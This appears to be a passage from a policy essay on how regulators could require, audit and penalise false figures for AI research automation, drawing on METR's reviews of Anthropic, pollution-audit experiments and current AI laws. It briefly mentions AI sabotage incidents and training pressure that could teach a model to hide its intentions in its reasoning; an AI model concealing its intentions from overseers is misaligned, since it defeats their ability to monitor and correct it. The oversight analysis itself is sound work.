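A combination would probably work best. Logs and outside review are useful at any level of automation, so every large developer could be required to have them, and only the full safeguards would depend on a trigger. If the unconditional duties accounted for $25 million of the $45 million, the largest distortion in the model would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. The regulator could require full safeguards when two of the four indicators pass their limits. At 1.9, with AI leading 26% of research and the other two indicators below their limits, the developer would have to keep logs and pay for a review but would not yet need full safeguards.

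### Public, confidential or aggregate figures

Publishing a figure lets outsiders challenge it, while reporting it confidentially removes its value as advertising. Chan and colleagues judge how sensitive each of their metrics is and recommend reporting four of them confidentially to governments.

| Metric | Sensitivity | Feasibility | Recommended for confidential reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff survey of productivity | Low | High | No |
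| Capital share of R&D spending | Moderate | High | Yes |
| Defects in AI output | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | No |
| Incidents of AI sabotage or hidden misbehaviour | Moderate to high | Low to moderate | Yes |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | High | Low to moderate | Yes |
| How the company divides its computing power | High | Moderate to high | Yes |

Companies are likely to be most willing to publish staff surveys, which are subjective, and least willing to publish how they divide their computing power, which they probably track carefully. A rule that relied on voluntary publication would therefore miss some of the best evidence.

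Industry aggregates protect individual companies' secrets and give none of them a number to advertise. With only a few developers, though, an average can hide the company that matters most. If five developers have an acceleration of 1.2 and a sixth has 2.6, the average is about 1.4. The regulator could instead publish how many developers have passed each level of acceleration. Even that may not protect secrets in a small industry, because a developer that knows its own figure can often work out something about its rivals' figures.

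A regulator can also publish a conclusion while keeping the evidence confidential, as METR largely had to do. METR could say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted evidence, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures help readers see how much they are taking on trust, but don't let them check the evidence. Mowshowitz suggests Congress should subpoena Anthropic to see the full report.

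The rule can require a developer to list every figure it has given to any audience and explain the differences, to stop it from giving investors a high figure and the regulator a low one.

### A one-page reporting template

A developer could fill in this form every quarter. The regulator would see every line, and the last column shows which lines the public would see.

| Line | What the developer enters | Public? |
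|---|---|---|
| 1. Coverage | Dates, teams, affiliates and contractors; anything left out | Yes |
| 2. Models | Every model staff could use, with the date most of them got access | No |
| 3. Progress acceleration | Central estimate, 95% interval and the result of every listed method, against the dated baseline | Yes |
| 4. AI's part in it | A range, with the evidence for other causes | Yes |
| 5. Merged code | Unedited AI lines, edited AI drafts, human lines and machine-generated lines | Yes |
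| 6. Code still in use | Share of AI-written lines remaining after three months | Yes |
| 7. Automation index | Share of work at each level, using the fixed tasks and weights | Yes |
| 8. Faults | Faults found after approval, by type of review | No |
| 9. Staff survey | Exact question, number asked, number of replies, median and mean; missing answers listed as missing | Yes |
| 10. Resources | Researcher headcount; computing for agents, experiments, training and customers | No |
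| 11. Changes | Every new definition, method or rater, with the last four reports recalculated | Yes |
| 12. Other figures | Automation figures given to investors, recruits or the press, and why they differ | Yes |
| 13. Internal estimates | All estimates of line 3 made during the quarter, including early drafts | No |
| 14. Omissions | What the public version leaves out, and whether it could change a conclusion | Yes |
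| 15. Responsibility | Name and signature of a senior officer | Yes |

For Anthropic in October 2026, line 3 would read "1.9 (1.5 to 2.8); other assumptions about task difficulty, 1.1 to 2.9; including other developers' models, 1.4". A reader would learn much more from that than from "less than a factor of 2". Line 13 would show the regulator any gap between the published figure and what staff privately believed. Outside auditors would have to check the confidential lines, since the public couldn't.

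Line 7 could start from Epoch AI's public list of more than sixty research tasks. Line 9 would prevent the miscount that METR found in Anthropic's February survey. The form's instructions could also require the larger sample and finer response options that METR recommended.

### Objections

Precise rules go out of date as research changes. Chan and colleagues accept that any set of metrics will need updating, and they expect people to spend more of their time checking experiments that AI has designed and run. A task list from 2026 might leave out much of that work. Tests also stop being useful once models do well on nearly all of them. In a summary of their paper, they note that this can happen even to the tests behind METR's time horizon, which METR designed to avoid it.

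The regulator could revise the definitions once a year, on a date it sets in advance, and require developers to report under both the old and new versions for the next four quarters. Developers then couldn't time a change to avoid a trigger, and readers could connect the old series to the new one. The definitions might still miss a new way of automating research for most of a year. To reduce that risk, the regulator could reserve the right to add a metric between revisions, but not to drop one.

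Another objection is that publishing a metric's details helps developers game it, but outsiders need those details to contest it. *How to game the METR plot* describes a time-horizon result in which only six samples covered tasks of two to four hours, most of them from one field. With six samples, one more success raises the success rate by 17 percentage points, and the post argues that a developer could improve its score by training on that field. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but it would also make mistakes harder to find. METR could criticise Anthropic's survey only because it could see how the company had asked the questions and counted the answers.

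For most metrics, the regulator can publish the method and keep only the sample secret. It could draw a random sample of tasks after the quarter ends, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will count, and release the sample a year later with confidential details removed. Outsiders could then criticise the method immediately and, once the sample is out, check how the regulator applied it.

Low triggers will also produce false alarms. METR, for example, thought that Anthropic's low-risk July models might already have crossed a low trigger. In a post on the August risk report, Mowshowitz predicted that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He wants companies to honour their thresholds even when they think a crossing "should not count".

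His case is strongest when the duties are light. If there is a 40% chance that a developer has crossed a trigger, a duty is worth imposing only if its benefit after a real crossing would be more than 2.5 times its burden. Keeping detailed logs probably meets that test, since it takes little effort and investigators can't reconstruct the logs later. Holding back a model for several months is much harder to justify at the same probability, especially if a rival with weaker safeguards would take the lead.

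## Auditing the figures and penalising false ones

Fixed definitions help only if someone is likely to catch a developer that reports a false figure. This is usually an auditor's job, but auditors may have reasons to be lenient with the company. The best evidence on how to prevent such leniency comes from factories in India.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In the state of Gujarat, highly polluting factories have to submit an environmental audit every year, and each factory chooses and pays its own auditor. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories were paying about 24,000 rupees for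 an audit that would cost roughly 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant. Many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the state regulator, Duflo and colleagues put a randomly chosen half of 473 factories under a different system for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
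2. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within two weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often by placing it just below. The new system cut these false reports by 80%, to about 6% of audits. The factories' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

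In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory wasn't paying it, so better auditors don't explain the result.

The experiment tested all four changes together, so it can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Repeat readings are a weak threat if a factory can still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

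This is harder to apply to AI because some AI metrics can't be rechecked as directly as a chimney, which a second engineer can measure again. A second auditor could recount a developer's merged code or rate the same tasks again, but a second estimate of progress acceleration would depend on the same disputed choices of baseline and benchmark. Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms, while very few organisations can assess a frontier AI company. Even with only three qualified auditors, a regulator could stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.

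### Records that staff can't easily alter

China tried to solve a similar problem by introducing monitors that measured and reported air pollution automatically, after many cities seem to have manipulated their counts of blue-sky days. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He, Jia and Liu (2022) compared readings from just before and just after each city's switch. Reported PM10 concentrations immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher.

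The air is unlikely to have become dirtier in city after city on the day each one changed its equipment, so the earlier readings were almost certainly too low. Some of the gap may reflect poor equipment rather than dishonesty. The low readings also affected people's choices, since online searches for face masks and air filters rose after the switch.

The closest equivalent for AI research is a log that software writes while agents work. A developer could send its regulator a daily cryptographic hash of the log, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. The regulator would learn nothing about the contents, but an auditor could later use the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the log since.

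A hash can't reveal work that the software never recorded. An auditor would have to look for missing work another way, for example by comparing the log with the company's computing bills. A hash also wouldn't prevent real manipulation, because the log would be accurate even if many of the approvals in it were pointless.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026 is the most detailed outside check of a research automation figure so far. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny, although Anthropic supplied free tokens that METR used mostly for data analysis. This avoids the most obvious problem in Gujarat, where the audited firms paid their auditors. But Anthropic still decided what METR could see and publish.

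Those terms have varied between METR's reviews of Anthropic's work:

| Review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers and interviews | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | No changes |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, October 2026 | The internal risk report only | Could veto publication or redact anything | No redactions; minor edits after feedback |
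| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

The middle row describes *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expected later work to have different terms. For the November assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

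The missing evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and, as Mowshowitz points out, the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't check METR's finding that there was no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration, even though that finding matters a great deal in deciding how urgently to act.

METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic during or before the work, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosure is useful, but a rule could go further and bar assessors from taking a job at the company for a year after the assessment. Some experts might then refuse to become assessors, and there aren't many qualified experts to begin with.

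The most serious conflict may be over access. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect whether companies let it in again. Even an evaluator that takes no fee needs access to do this kind of work, so a company could put unspoken pressure on METR, much as a Gujarati factory could on its auditor.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted.

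Gyges is right about authority, which doesn't depend on anyone's character. The charge of bias is less convincing, because METR has repeatedly published conclusions that Anthropic can't have welcomed. In May 2026, METR wrote that it did not think an Anthropic risk report adequately supported its conclusion about automated research. In November it criticised the wording of the August report. These cases show that METR will disagree with Anthropic over evidence it has seen, but they are much weaker evidence that METR would detect something Anthropic had decided to hide.

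When METR released its 2025 sabotage review, it said it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review". METR's access has improved a lot since then, but it still relied on records and staff that Anthropic provided. Anthropic could also still cancel planned checks, and it cancelled one on how it divided its computing power.

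In October Anthropic announced a broader programme in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which promises a METR team "employee-like access" and names two other evaluators, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Under its criteria for independence, evaluators should not own shares in Anthropic or depend on it financially or operationally. Having several evaluators makes it harder for Anthropic to drop one quietly. A law could protect them further by fixing the length of their appointment and the scope of their checks in advance, and by requiring the company to explain publicly why it dropped any check.

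### What an audit needs

A company can unintentionally give an auditor a wrong answer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a checklist of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was about whether training had put pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide its intentions. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. It investigated only after METR asked for details, then found that its answer might be wrong and revised its report.

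An auditor of a research automation figure therefore needs the raw records behind it, including code histories, agent logs, survey responses and computing bills. Summaries aren't enough, because someone at the company has already decided what to leave out. The auditor should also run its own searches. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR estimates of how much computing had gone into successive models, but METR couldn't directly verify them and could only report what it had been told.

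The auditor should choose tasks at random from the full log. If a developer has misrated 5% of its tasks, the chance that a random sample of 200 contains none of them is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 30,000. If the developer has misrated only 1%, the chance rises to 13%.

Checking whether a figure is above a trigger takes a much bigger sample. Suppose AI really leads 26% of a company's tasks. An estimate from 200 tasks has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so it couldn't show whether the company had passed a trigger of 25%. Reducing the margin to two points takes about 1,850 tasks. At 20 minutes each, that is more than 600 hours, or about 15 weeks for one person. A regulator should decide which of these jobs it wants done before it sets the auditor's budget.

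People from outside the company should then rate the sampled tasks without knowing the developer's ratings. The auditor should follow up on disagreements in both directions, which Anthropic failed to do with its February survey.

Records can't show everything, so the auditor also has to interview staff in private. METR's 2025 review offers a model for this. METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to the checklist, so that they couldn't repeat those answers. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

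One interview can't provide much reassurance. Suppose one in ten of the relevant staff knows that a figure is misleading and would admit it if asked. An interview with one randomly chosen member of staff would miss the problem 90% of the time, and 15 such interviews would all miss it about 21% of the time. The auditor should choose interviewees from the payroll, because volunteers may be unusually loyal or unhappy.

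### Staff who report a false figure

Some employees will know about problems that auditors don't think to ask about. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether anyone had blown the whistle on the risk report. The company replied that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no reports of relevant violations of its safety policy. This is mildly reassuring, but only if staff trust the internal channel and the company accurately describes the complaints it receives.

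California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain problems to the state attorney general or federal authorities. They can report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

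An engineer who maintains the software that counts AI-written code might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected violation of any law to a government agency. It would not cover reports about figures that mislead without breaking a law, such as a share of AI-written code whose counting rule changed just before publication.

US securities law gives staff a stronger reason to report an overstatement than an understatement. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million. An employee could therefore earn a large award for reporting that a company inflated a figure in its prospectus, but no equivalent reward exists for reporting that a company lowered a figure to stay under a safety trigger. A rule that creates such a trigger could close this gap by extending protection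 to anyone who helps produce the figure and by paying for information that exposes a false one.

### What current rules cover

None of the main frontier AI laws appears to require a developer to publish a research automation figure, but several could still apply if a developer publishes a false one.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | How it could apply |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Bans some false statements about catastrophic risk and safety frameworks |
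| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Lets the attorney general sue over false statements |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027; audits from 2028 | Requires yearly independent audits of large developers |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Commission can fine since August 2026 | Penalises misleading information given to the Commission |
| White House accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Could add automation figures to its standards |
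| FTC Act | In force | Bans deceptive claims to consumers |

California comes closest to a direct ban on false figures. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not make such statements about whether they are following their own published safety framework. A claim that AI writes 90% of a company's code probably falls outside both bans, but a claim that the company has not reached a research trigger in its framework could fall within the second.

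The Act exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that reported an acceleration below two could probably rely on this exemption if its best estimate was 1.97, but probably not if its internal documents consistently gave a figure of 2.4. Investigators would need those documents to tell the two cases apart, so a rule should require developers to keep them.

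SB 53 also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, by default every three months. The summaries are exempt from public records requests. The state could ask for automation figures through the same channel.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. As in the earlier examples, a fine that small would do little by itself to deter a large developer.

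New York's RAISE Act covers developers of similar size. They will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In July 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster described Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If a developer's framework contains an automation trigger, an auditor checking compliance may have to ask how the company measured automation. The value of these audits will depend on who chooses the auditors and what the auditors can see. If developers can freely hire and replace auditors, Illinois may get the kind of audit market that Gujarat had before the experiment.

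**The European Union** can impose far larger fines. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. It can fine them for an incorrect or misleading answer, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission could ask for an automation figure if it needed one to assess compliance. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice must assess risks including loss of control over AI, and are generally expected to use independent external evaluators. But the Act mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

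The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they know what standard to apply. Companies that have signed contracts by then may resist adding checks the new standards require.

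The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. According to CBS News, it wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It has not accused either company of publishing a false automation figure. Its power to act against deceptive practices could cover a false figure if a company used it to sell a coding tool. However, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a deceptive claim unless the claim violates an earlier order against that company.

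These rules constrain a developer least when it publicly understates its automation, as long as the statement isn't about catastrophic risk or its safety framework. Investors rarely sue over understatements, and consumers lose little from them. Lawmakers could close this gap by banning knowingly false or misleading automation figures, whether they are too high or too low, and whoever receives them. The ban would need a good-faith exemption like California's, because a developer that fears punishment for honest mistakes will publish as little as possible.

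### Commercial secrecy and public checking

Anthropic says it keeps evidence from the public because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. As with the August risk report, these are better reasons for hiding how a technique works than for hiding the size of a measured effect. A company could also use them as an excuse to hide embarrassing evidence.

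In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the scope of its own redactions, the reasons for them, how they were balanced against the public interest, and whether they affected any disagreement. METR found that the redactions were small and struck a reasonable balance. By November 2026 the redactions covered most of the key evidence. If an outside reviewer applied the same four tests every time, it would be harder for a company to expand its redactions unnoticed.

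Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. If evaluators have to rely on private judgement, other researchers can't find the flaws in their methods and develop better ones.

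The objection applies to some automation figures more than others. An auditor can already check a count of merged lines or a survey median by testing whether the records match the stated rule. Progress acceleration is closer to what Cotra describes. METR's researchers disagreed with one another and thought that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Calling such an assessment an audit could lead readers to trust it more than they should.

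A second team could examine the same confidential evidence and make its own estimate before seeing the first team's. If one team concluded that progress had doubled and the other that it had increased by 30%, the public would learn, without seeing any secrets, how much the estimates depend on judgement. If the teams agreed, readers would have more reason to trust the estimate, although two teams with similar backgrounds might share the same blind spots.

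Some evidence could also become public after a delay. SB 53 requires developers that redact a published safety document to describe what they removed and why, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow, and to keep the original for five years. A rule for automation figures could add a release date, perhaps a year later, with exceptions for information that would still be dangerous. Technical secrets lose their commercial value sooner when AI research moves faster. Evidence from autumn 2026 would come out too late to affect decisions made that winter, but outsiders could use it to check whether METR had judged it well and to decide how far to trust the next assessment.
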